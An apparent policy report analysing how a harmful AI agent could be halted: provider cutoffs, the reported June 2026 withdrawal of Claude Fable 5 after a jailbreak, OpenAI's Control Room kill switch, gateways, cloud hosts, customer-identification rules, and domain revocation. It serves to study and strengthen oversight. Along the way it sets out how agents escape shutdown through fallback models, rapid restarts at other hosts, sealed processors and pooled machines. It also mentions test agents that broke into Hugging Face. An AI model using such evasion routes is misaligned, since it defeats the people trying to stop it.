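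The arithmetic is sound, but the sample does much of the work. Of the 76 servers that responded, 56 came from Smithery, and all 56 had addresses under the same Smithery domain. Sohail acknowledges that his sampling, with 150 addresses from one source and 29 from the other, inflates that figure. The servers from the official registry give a milder picture. At least nine of the 20 that responded must be on Cloudflare's network, because Smithery can account for no more than 56 of Cloudflare's 65. If it accounts for exactly 56, the official servers divide into groups of nine, three, three, three, one and one, and their index is

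H = (81 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 400 = 0.275

That is just above Sohail's threshold, and Cloudflare's share falls to 45%. Neither sample includes tool servers on users' own machines or inside companies. The data are from June 2025, and Sohail expects the distribution to change quickly.

Sohail describes Cloudflare's network as "hosting" 85.5% of the servers, but his method cannot establish that. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its own machines, and it also forwards visitors' requests to machines elsewhere. An address lookup returns Cloudflare in both cases, and Sohail did not test which one applied. Cloudflare's reach is the same either way, because it can refuse the requests. Its hold is weaker when it only forwards requests, because the server's owner can leave the server running and connect it to the internet by another route.

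Smithery may be the more useful control point for its own servers. Its gateway sits in front of them and required callers to provide credentials at 53 of the 56, so Smithery can refuse a caller no matter which machine runs the tool.

### Agents arriving at websites

Counting agents at the websites they visit could include every agent that uses the web, whatever model it runs on, but sites often can't tell agents from people. A browser attaches a label to each request, the user-agent string, which gives its name and version, and any program can copy another's label. A site can check the label against the internet addresses that a developer has published for its agent. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, seven publish both a stable label and a range of addresses. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that also signs its requests cryptographically, which lets sites verify them against OpenAI's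 public key.

By contrast, six products use labels like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, which makes their requests look like a person's. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser, publishes labels for its crawler and for the fetching it does on users' behalf, but Staufer and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report of undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels and got around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

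A count based on declared identities therefore gives a lower bound and also distorts the shares. Suppose all 30 products sent the same number of requests. A count that accepted only published labels with matching addresses would find seven of them, or 23% of the traffic. ChatGPT Agent would make up 14% of the count but only 3% of the real total. Websites can already recognize and refuse the agents in such a count, so it makes agents in general look easier to block than they are.

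### Agents outside every sample

The network in front of public tool servers looks like the most concentrated of the layers with published measurements, but that finding rests on a sample of 76 servers that overrepresents one platform. At the end of 2025, finished products relied mostly on models from three companies. Model hosting is now becoming less concentrated, even as one DeepSeek model gains share, because dozens of companies can serve the same model files. The clearest evidence of this change comes from OpenRouter's customers, who may not be typical.

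None of these figures covers private agents that call a provider directly or agents with locally run models. Internet scans can find self-hosted model servers whose owners have left them open to strangers, but a model that answers only to programs on the same machine gives a scanner nothing to find. Somebody planning a halt can still calculate how much this ignorance matters. Let c be the share of the relevant agents that a sample represents, m the reach measured in the sample and u the unknown reach among the rest:

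overall reach = c × m + (1 − c) × u

If a sample covers a fraction c of all the agents concerned, and a supplier reaches a fraction m of the sample, the supplier's overall reach lies between c × m and c × m + (1 − c), because it could reach none or all of the agents outside the sample. For example, if a supplier reaches 85% of a sample that covers half of all the agents, its overall reach is between 43% and 93%. If the sample covers 90% of the agents, the range narrows to between 77% and 87%. Measuring m more precisely hardly helps in the first case, because most of the uncertainty comes from uncounted agents. These agents are also likely to differ from the rest, since an operator who expects a takedown has a reason to avoid the most popular supplier.

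## Cutting off a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted model sends the model's provider a request at every step, so the provider can interrupt the agent at its next step. Few others with the power to stop an agent can act as quickly. The provider can refuse a single request, withdraw the model from everybody, or take measures in between. Narrow measures require it to know a good deal about the agent, but withdrawing the model requires knowing almost nothing about who is using it.

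### Six measures, from narrow to broad

| Measure | What the provider must know first | What happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | That this request serves a forbidden purpose | The program gets a refusal, or a weaker model's answer, and carries on from there |
| Limit the rate | How many requests a customer sends | The work continues more slowly |
| Revoke a key | Which access key the agent uses | Calls with that key fail, while the account's other keys still work |
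| Ban an account | Which account is behind the key, and whether its holder is to blame | Calls fail for every program on the account, including lawful ones |
| Block a region | Where the customer is | Calls from that region fail, whoever sends them |
| Withdraw a model | Only which model to remove | Calls to that model fail for everyone, while calls to other models go through |

The provider has to recognize a request's purpose from its text before it can refuse it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, automated filters that sort requests by content. According to Perez, these filters sent requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. An agent that sends such a request still gets an answer, so it continues its task with poorer help.

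Filters of this kind would probably miss the laptop agent, because an offer of refurbished laptops reads the same whether or not the laptops exist. The fraud would show up only in the correspondence as a whole, as deposits arrive and no laptops ship. To find such patterns, the provider has to keep records. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and that this had real drawbacks with customers. It also acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad.

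A provider needs to know much less to impose a rate limit, since it only has to count calls, but the limit rarely stops an agent. Suppose the laptop agent makes three model calls for each offer it writes, and the provider limits it to 60 calls an hour. The agent can still send 20 offers an hour, or 480 a day. A rate limit works better against an agent whose harm depends on volume, such as one that tries to overwhelm a website.

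Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, but the account holder can usually create another in a minute. Revocation is the right measure for a stolen key, because the rightful owner keeps the account. To stop the laptop agent's operator, the provider would have to close the shared account. The operator can then try to open a new one under another name. To keep them out, the provider has to link the new account to the old one, for instance through a payment card, a network address or a distinctive set of instructions.

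OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports that often describe accounts they have closed for misuse. A count of closed accounts is weak evidence of a halt, because one person may have opened many of them. Even a report that counted returning users would give only an upper limit on the hold. If a provider closed the accounts of 100 people and recognized 20 of them on new accounts a month later, the hold would be at most 0.8, because some of the other 80 might have returned unrecognized or moved to a competitor.

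Blocking a region by network address is hard to do accurately. An address gives only the approximate location of a machine, and an agent often runs on a rented server in a different country from its operator. Such a block misses an operator in the blocked region who rents a server outside it, and it stops a lawful customer who is traveling there. Billing details help, but they identify only the payer, which may be a business with customers in many countries.

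All six measures act on future calls, so instructions the model has already returned still go through, like the laptop agent's scheduled offers. Work that depends on the next reply stops partway, which can itself cause harm. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, gives the example of a trading assistant that loses its main model in the middle of an open strategy, leaving its investments in the market with nothing deciding when to sell them. Before cutting off such an agent, a provider would ideally warn someone who can take over, though warning a malicious operator would defeat the purpose.

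### The withdrawal of June 2026

The June 2026 case is the best-documented example of the broadest measure. Anthropic had released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a program it ran with the US government. It released Claude Fable 5, the same model with the classifiers in place, to the public on June 9.

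At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic, which objected to it.

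Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and it disabled both models for all customers the same day. According to headlines that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down (Axios), and the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by June 26 (New York Times). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable on June 30 and made it available worldwide on July 1, after training a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. Fable had been on the market for three days before the shutdown and was then unavailable for almost three weeks.

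The speed is impressive, but the case was unusually easy. The provider only had to remove two named models from its own servers, and a legal order had already settled whether it should. It did not have to find an agent, trace an account or decide whether a customer was lying. The 90 minutes therefore cover only the time the provider took to carry out a decision, not the time the government took to learn of the jailbreak and write the order. With the laptop agent, the equivalent delay is the days somebody might spend working out which model it uses.

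Everyone who used Fable or Mythos lost access to them, but Anthropic's other models remained available. An agent that could switch to an older Claude model needed no new provider, and perhaps not even a new key. Anthropic's statement does not include the number of agents that stopped. Agents that needed only a capable model probably kept running, and the withdrawal would have been most effective at stopping agents that needed something only these two models could do. Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak revealed any such ability, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders with the same codebase could test the claim.

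According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not call for a general shutdown, but American customers lost the models too, as did the cyber-defenders who had Mythos for protective work. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", presumably meaning the number who could use it, since it had been public for only three days.

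Better identification of users would have limited the damage. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that AI developers and their customers now need to consider internal controls to establish users' nationality. But such checks would require every user to hand over identity documents so that the provider could exclude some of them. They would also work poorly for agents, because an American firm may hold the account while its agent answers questions from people all over the world who have no direct relationship with the provider.

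A government can avoid most of this damage by acting before release. OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 that same summer at the government's request. Nobody had yet built a business on the model, so the delay harmed OpenAI's customers less than a recall would have.

Anthropic got its models back online by replacing withdrawal, the broadest measure on the list, with the narrowest, a filter that refuses one kind of request. Withdrawing a model can give a company time to build a more targeted control, but the company has to know what that control should block.

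### A stop mechanism at the provider: Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system for cutting off its own research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track all research workloads that draw output from a model and to stop any of them quickly. The announcement followed the July incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a job's access to a hosted model. A researcher who starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, gets an identification number for it from Control Room. Jobs that run agents must also be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time a job requests output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with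 Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated and the engine refuses the job's further requests.

OpenAI put the check at the inference engine because research jobs run on many different programs that change constantly, while the engines are few and uniform. The agent's own program does not have to cooperate. Any model provider has this advantage over an outside agent, and Control Room makes it systematic, with one order covering every model and engine that the job uses.

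OpenAI says model output stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The engines briefly store recent authorizations so they don't have to check every request, and the company is working to remove the delay this causes. If 1,200 agents, about the number in the July incident, each called the model every five seconds, they would receive 8,400 more replies before the stop took full effect.

Deciding to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it. In August, OpenAI said it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a warning about it is a false alarm. If they used the full half hour and the stop then took 35 seconds, the stop would be about 2% of the total time. A monitoring system that orders the stop itself would be faster but might interrupt more innocent work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power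 used for the model output it covers, although this varies a lot between jobs.

The engines also deny all requests whenever Control Room is unavailable. This "fail-closed" design keeps an agent from escaping by disabling the control, but it makes an ordinary outage as disruptive as a deliberate shutdown of all the company's research. A provider with paying customers would find this hard to accept, and OpenAI has not extended the system to its public models, which run on separate, more centralized infrastructure with existing systems for taking a model down.

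So Control Room would not stop the laptop agent, even if the agent used an OpenAI model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that even within OpenAI, a research process may keep running after it loses authorization, though it gets no more model output through the controlled system. Cutting off that output does not by itself stop actions the process has already started, or an agent that reaches another company's model. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms, and no independent test results, so the 35-second figure is the company's own claim.

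### A stop mechanism at the customer: gateways

Firms that route their agents through a gateway can also refuse an agent there, without involving the model provider.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced an AI Kill Switch of this kind on November 3, 2026. An administrator selects a misbehaving agent and orders the stop, and the system records the action. In its press release, CrowdStrike promises that the product will terminate the agent where it runs, keep it from restarting on the chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. But CrowdStrike also says there that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer running the agent's program). On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product more modestly, as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment.

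An agent that loses its model at the gateway may still have a running program with working credentials. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), controls over endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development at the launch. The product is also very new, so there has been little time to see how it performs in a real incident. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that CrowdStrike's gateway was in pre-beta testing. In another SiliconANGLE report that month, a CrowdStrike executive said the company did not yet have a kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect.

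A gateway can stop one agent without affecting the firm's other agents on the same model, so it causes less unintended disruption than most measures available to the provider. Other security companies offer similar controls. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend an agent or only its access to particular tools and data, and Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

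These products work only on agents whose traffic the firm controls. The laptop agent's operator is unlikely to install one, and the victims can't put a gateway in front of someone else's program. Even inside a firm, an employee's agent may bypass the gateway by calling a model directly. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that the harder problem is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterward what it did. His company works on detection and response, so he has a stake in this argument, but it fits OpenAI's figures, in which the human decision can take fifty times as long as the stop.

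### Switching to another model

A provider's halt most commonly fails because the agent's program switches to a different model. BeInCrypto notes that a well-built cryptocurrency agent may stay online when its main model disappears, with the same interface and access to funds. The substitute may judge risk differently, have fewer tools or follow different safety rules. Cutting off the first model can therefore leave the agent running in a worse state, which is a reason to check for a fallback setting before cutting off an agent that handles money.

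How much ability the agent loses depends partly on what its program supplies. According to BeInCrypto, the venture capital firm a16z Crypto tested whether agents could reproduce known attacks on financial software. They succeeded about 10% of the time in a basic setup and 70% of the time when they had structured knowledge from real attacks. The experiment compared setups rather than models, so it is only indirect evidence about switching models. Still, it suggests that good notes and instructions can matter a great deal, and the operator keeps these when the provider closes the account.

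Routing services such as OpenRouter make switching even easier, and they make it harder for a model provider to find the agent. If the laptop agent calls a model through such a service, the provider may see only the service's account, which thousands of customers share. The provider can either ask the service to remove the agent or cut off the service entirely.

Cutting off an intermediary affects all its customers, and a contract may delay the cutoff. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It proposed a shutoff on November 12, which gave any agent that depended on OpenAI through Cursor 76 days to find an alternative. This was the longest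 notice that the contract provided, and OpenAI chose it for the sake of Cursor's users, so the case does not show how quickly OpenAI could act in an emergency.

If an agent reaches a hosted model through a routing service, that service is usually the better company to approach first. It knows which of its customers sent each request, so it can act much more precisely than the model provider.

### Stolen keys

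An agent using a stolen key looks to the provider like a customer who has paid its bills for years. The first sign of trouble may be a jump in use or the customer's complaint about the bill. Banning the account would punish the victim and leave the thief free to use another key. Revoking the key is better targeted, but it also stops the customer's own programs until somebody installs a new key, which can take longer than the thief needs to switch to another one.

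Limits on each key reduce the damage done before anybody notices a theft. If a customer caps a key at the spending its program normally needs, or restricts it to the firm's own network addresses, a thief gets much less from it. The customer is a control point too, because it can set these limits without knowing that any particular agent exists.

### Third-party hosts of open-weight models

When the laptop agent's fallback is an open-weight model on a rented service, the host has to cut off the agent's access, because the model's developer cannot. The host can take the same six measures as any other provider, but withdrawing the model removes only the host's copy.

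The difficulty is the number of hosts. Suppose that each host, when asked, refuses the agent with a probability of 0.9, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is

P = 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of hosts available to the agent. With three hosts it is 73%, with ten it is 35%, and with the 40 or so that offer the leading DeepSeek model through OpenRouter it is about 1.5%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption if the hosts share what they know, because one company's finding could then persuade the others. It is optimistic if the operator deliberately looks for a host that ignores complaints.

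For an unattended agent, n is usually much smaller than the size of the market. The laptop agent's program can use only the services for which its operator left a working key, perhaps two or three. Someone who obtains its configuration file, for example from the company hosting its server, can contact every host listed there at once. If they contact the hosts one at a time, the program will have moved to the next host before the first answers the complaint.

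## Shutting down the machines an agent runs on

The program that drives an agent and the model it calls usually run on different machines. The program does little computing, so the laptop agent's program could run on a rented server that costs a few dollars a month. The model needs graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. When an agent uses a hosted model, the operator never deals with the GPUs. They become a separate control point when the operator rents them to run an open-weight model.

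### The program's server and the model's GPUs

Suppose the laptop agent's operator has rented a small server from one company and GPUs from another. If the first company shuts down the server, the loop ends and that copy sends no more offers. The GPUs sit idle but remain available to any other program that calls them. If the second company withdraws the GPUs instead, the effect is much like a provider cutting off a hosted model. The program stays up and resumes work once a fallback setting or a person connects it to another model.

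The program is also much quicker to move than the model. Its notes might take up 5 megabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 0.04 seconds. Copying a 400-gigabyte model file over the same connection takes about 53 minutes, if the new host doesn't already have a copy. Suitable GPUs are scarcer than cheap servers. Shutting down the server is usually the faster way to stop one agent, but withdrawing the GPUs can have a longer effect if the program has no hosted model to fall back on.

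### From complaint to restart

A host usually learns of a harmful agent from a complaint or its own monitoring. A victim of the laptop fraud can look up the internet address behind the shop's domain, and public registers show which company holds that address. If the site uses a forwarding service such as Cloudflare, the victim has to ask that service who the real host is.

The host then has to match the address to a customer. It also needs the time of the incident, because hosts reassign addresses. With both, it can find the machine and the account that pays for it, which is enough for a shutdown. Identifying the person behind the account is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses among the data that hosts already collect, and notes that customers can fake much of it. If the account belongs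 to a reseller, the host may know only the reseller, and must then pass the complaint on or cut off all of the reseller's customers.

If the host cuts the machine's network connection, the offers stop at once and the memory and disk stay intact. Switching off the power erases whatever the program held only in memory, which may include keys and unfinished correspondence. Stopping a single machine can also fail, because many cloud accounts have a setting that automatically replaces a machine that goes down. Suspending the whole account avoids this. Heim and colleagues rate account suspension as highly feasible and say that hosts use it widely.

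The host should copy the disk and its own records before it deletes anything, since they may help locate the rest of the operation. The laptop agent's configuration file, for instance, might show where the second copy runs. A host won't normally give these files to a victim, but the police can seek them with a court order. Hosts eventually delete the data of closed accounts, so it makes sense to include a preservation request in the first complaint.

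Meanwhile the operator can start the program at another host. Let u be the average time a copy runs before its host removes it, and d the time the operator needs to start the next one. The share of the time during which the agent is running is

f = u / (u + d)

In a hypothetical case where hosts take 72 hours to act and a restart takes two, the agent runs 97% of the time (72/74), even though every takedown succeeds. If hosts acted in two hours, it would run half the time. An agent that nobody looks after may have no way to restart, so a single suspension can be permanent. Hosts can lengthen the restart time by warning each other about customers they have removed. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud.

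### What the host can see

Heim and colleagues categorized the data that a host could use to check on its customers. The last column below applies their categories to the laptop agent.

| Data | Does the host have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would show about the laptop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, card, network addresses | Yes | Much of it | Who pays, perhaps under a false name |
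| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly | One small server that is always on |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, with slower performance | Nothing unusual |
| Load on each AI chip | Some hosts do | Partly, with slower performance | Probably that a model is running, if the operator rents GPUs |
| Code and data | Normally no, by design | Not applicable | The fraud itself |

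Only the machine's contents would reveal the fraud, and hosts generally promise not to look at them. Other data can show what kind of computing a customer does. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software trained on chip-level measurements told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers mostly produced such data by running the workloads themselves, so conditions were more controlled than in a commercial data center.

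Even 95% accuracy would be too low for automatic shutdowns. Suppose ten of a host's 10,000 GPU customers run harmful agents, and a detector is right 95% of the time about harmful and harmless customers alike. It would flag nine or ten harmful customers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct. This assumes the detector can recognize harm, which is much harder than recognizing a type of model, because a GPU serving a fraudulent agent does the same calculations as one serving a help desk.

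For the same reason, a host cannot carry out an order to stop every copy of a particular model on its machines. Heim and colleagues judged this impossible without direct access to customers' code or data. A host can, however, reliably stop an account or machine that somebody has identified for it.

### Large clouds, GPU rental firms and marketplaces

Large clouds such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud take payment details, forbid fraud in their terms of use and have staff who handle complaints from the public. Specialist GPU rental firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda keep similar records, judging by the privacy policies that Heim and colleagues consulted. These policies list the information a company may collect, including government identity documents, but not how carefully the company checks it. A smaller firm may also have nobody reading complaints at the weekend. The effect of this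 is hard to judge because hosts rarely publish their response times.

GPU rental firms also seldom receive complaints, because nothing in a laptop offer shows which GPUs produced the text. The company hosting the program can often see the address its customer's server sends requests to, so it may be the only outsider that can lead an investigator to the GPU host.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes marketplaces of privately owned machines, where anyone from a data center operator to a hobbyist at home can rent out spare computing power and customers pay in cryptocurrency without needing anyone's permission. The only record of a customer may be a wallet address. Software applies most of the rules, matches jobs to machines and releases payment, and there may be nobody to handle complaints. The owner of a machine can withdraw it, but the customer can then rent another.

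How hard it is to stop an agent running on machines from a marketplace depends on whether anyone runs the marketplace. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, studied networks that train models on pooled machines. They found that most still had a central server or an organization that assigned the work, and that none was fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for that. An organization that runs a marketplace can refuse a customer. In a true peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines would reorganize when one dropped out, and there might be, they write, "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They mainly studied training, but they report that developers are also working on running finished models this way.

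### Rules on knowing the customer

US officials have tried to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks must, partly because rented computing can be withdrawn. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that an exporting country controls where a chip first goes but has no direct control over who gets it afterward, whereas a cloud company can restrict access by location.

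On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule on "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services to train large AI models. The definition of the service, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, had no minimum size, so the rule would have covered the laptop agent's cheap server if the host was American and the operator foreign. The host would probably have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign.

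The proposal was not binding. It invited comments until April 29, 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, President Biden's order on AI. Two months after the proposal, Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers, but only to those using enough computing to build or run the most advanced models, so as to spare individuals and small firms. That limit is sensible for overseeing AI developers, but it leaves out nearly every agent program. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was too slow even to deal with developers who split one large training job among several clouds.

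A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026, but its purpose is to keep computing power from China and other restricted countries. Earlier guidance had treated renting out computing capacity as outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier of advanced chips needs a license if it knows the chips will be used to give companies from those countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about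 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips. Companies that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

The rule also requires suppliers to ask foreign data centers about their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data center refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, while Jones Day calls a refusal a warning sign. Either way, large data centers have a new reason to learn who uses their machines. But they will be looking for companies that are headquartered in particular countries and use hundreds of chips, so the laptop agent's host has no new questions to ask.

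### Sealed machines and infrastructural hardness

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, hides most of what a host could otherwise learn by looking inside. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that it can become practically impossible for any single party to shut down an agent running in one. They describe six layers: the physical network, the internet's protocols, a blockchain, the marketplace that supplies machines, the sealed environment, and the agent itself with its keys and memory. Infrastructural hardness, their measure of resistance to any single party, rises when many independent machines do the computing, when only the agent holds its keys, when no one can alter the code after release, and when the agent has enough money not to depend on one supplier. The same program on an ordinary cloud has low hardness, however capable its model is.

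Their leading example is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a marketplace for sealed computing, launched in December 2024. Each agent on it issues a cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, the agent's program shuts itself down. Hu and Rong rate this arrangement as close to the maximum level of sovereignty because, they claim, not even the developers can end an agent.

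Their earlier study contradicts this. In 2025, after two interviews with the core developers, Hu and Rong wrote that the developers had a "kill switch" that let them end any agent at will. The later paper does not mention the switch. The developers may have removed it between the two papers, but the 2025 account deserves more weight because it is closer to the system and more detailed. Hu and Rong also reported in 2025 that the developers changed how new agents launched their tokens after automated traders had bought up the early ones.

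The machines running Spore.fun's agents also had an identifiable host. Phala says its own sealed servers run the agents, so the agents were paying rent to a network whose team had also designed the experiment. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but all of them were gone by May 2025, leaving only the original to shut down. It had about $114,000 in its wallet.

The owner of a sealed machine can still switch it off, but may not know which agent is inside, so an order to stop an agent has to name the machine. An investigator may be able to find that machine by tracing rent payments, since many of these networks record them on a public blockchain. If the agent's keys existed only inside the machine, shutting it down cuts the agent off from its wallet and accounts for good. If another sealed machine can recover the keys from a backup, the agent can continue, and whoever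 runs the backup service becomes another control point. The chip maker vouches for the certificates that a sealed environment uses to prove it is genuine. If it withdrew them, a careful backup service would refuse to release keys to that machine. Withdrawing certificates for a whole type of processor would also disrupt every lawful user of it.

Hu and Rong's claim is therefore more defensible as a claim about pools of machines. No single owner can end an agent that can move among thousands of owners and take its keys along. They allow that several parties acting together might succeed, and their remark that an agent stays vulnerable at every layer limits hardness more than their scale suggests. Suppose that an agent needs all six layers, that they fail independently, and that five of them each have a 99% chance of serving it for another month while the sixth has a 50% chance. The agent's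 chance of lasting the month is

0.99⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

Even if the failures are related, the agent is no more likely to keep running than the weakest layer it depends on. Improving its sealed processor therefore won't help if its marketplace is about to drop it.

The same applies outside the sealed machine. Truth Terminal, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, ranks below Spore.fun because it depends on X, although a token associated with it peaked at $1 billion in value. But the Spore.fun agents also found their buyers on X, which caps daily posts and requires accounts that use its developer tools to have a verified phone number. The two were about equally exposed on this layer, and if the Spore.fun agents had lost their audience, they would also have lost the income that paid the rent.

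### Agents that find their own machines

Some researchers worry that an agent could move to new hardware without its operator's help. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an agent that arranges its own computing with a cloud company. He argues that nobody could then turn it off, because either the agent is paying for the service or the people paying do not know it is there. In both cases, someone could still turn it off but has no reason yet to do so. An agent that pays looks like any other customer until someone complains, and one that hides in somebody else's account may be discovered through the bill, as a stolen key is.

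John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies in the same article that the strongest current models need massive data centers, so few places could host a runaway copy. That is a good argument about the model, but the agent's program can run almost anywhere and call a model hosted elsewhere. In evaluations, agents have been more reliable at individual steps, such as setting up a server with an account they were given, than at the whole task of obtaining a computer when starting with no account, money or identity. Identity and payment checks at sign-up may therefore be a bigger obstacle to an unaided agent than to a human operator, who can use someone else's name.

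## Withdrawing domain names, certificates and directory entries

An agent whose server goes down can restart at another host and keep its customers if they can still find it under its old name. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Removing the agent's name from DNS affects the agent wherever its program runs, so whoever requests the removal doesn't need to know which host or model the agent uses.

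### The names behind agent protocols

Under A2A, a caller that knows an agent's domain fetches the agent card from a fixed path on that domain. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* recommends this method for public agents, and the Agentic AI Foundation says callers can also get a card from a registry. Either way, the card gives a web address for requests, which normally contains a domain name.

ANP's recommended identifier method, did:wba, starts from a domain name, although decentralized identifiers in general need no central registration authority, according to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (2025). In an example from a W3C Community Group draft, `did:wba:agent.example.com:alice` leads to a file containing the agent's public key, in the folder "alice" on the server agent.example.com.

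A service that receives a signed request from the agent has to fetch that file to check the signature. If the domain no longer resolves to an address, the service cannot check the signature unless it kept a copy of the file. An agent that identifies itself this way therefore needs its domain even for outgoing calls. Here the decentralized identifier gives domain companies more power over the agent than an ordinary access key would, because signing in with a key does not depend on the agent's domain.

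### Proposed naming services

Several groups have proposed naming systems for agents in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts have no official standing. GoDaddy, a large registrar, and Infoblox, which sells DNS services, jointly promote two of these proposals, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*.

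*DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a domain's owner publish a DNS record for each agent, with its protocol and optionally its numerical address. The record can prove that the domain's owner published it but, as the draft warns, cannot show that the agent behaves well.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) adds a registration authority that can refuse to register an agent. An agent's name consists of a version number and a domain. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, obtains certificates for the agent and enters the registration in a log from which nobody can delete anything. It can also revoke a registration permanently, and the log then shows the revocation. Under a later revision posted by the IETF (2026), a revocation should take no more than five minutes to reach the systems that callers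 consult. If the agent's domain lapses, the authority revokes the registration after repeated checks of the domain fail.

An ANS revocation only affects callers who check for it. A caller that cannot reach the log falls back on weaker checks and records the downgrade, whereas an outage of OpenAI's Control Room blocks every request. The laptop agent could also skip ANS and answer ordinary A2A requests. ANS would become a useful control point only if many buyers' agents refused to deal with unregistered sellers. Its designers have left the rules for settling disputes to a future document.

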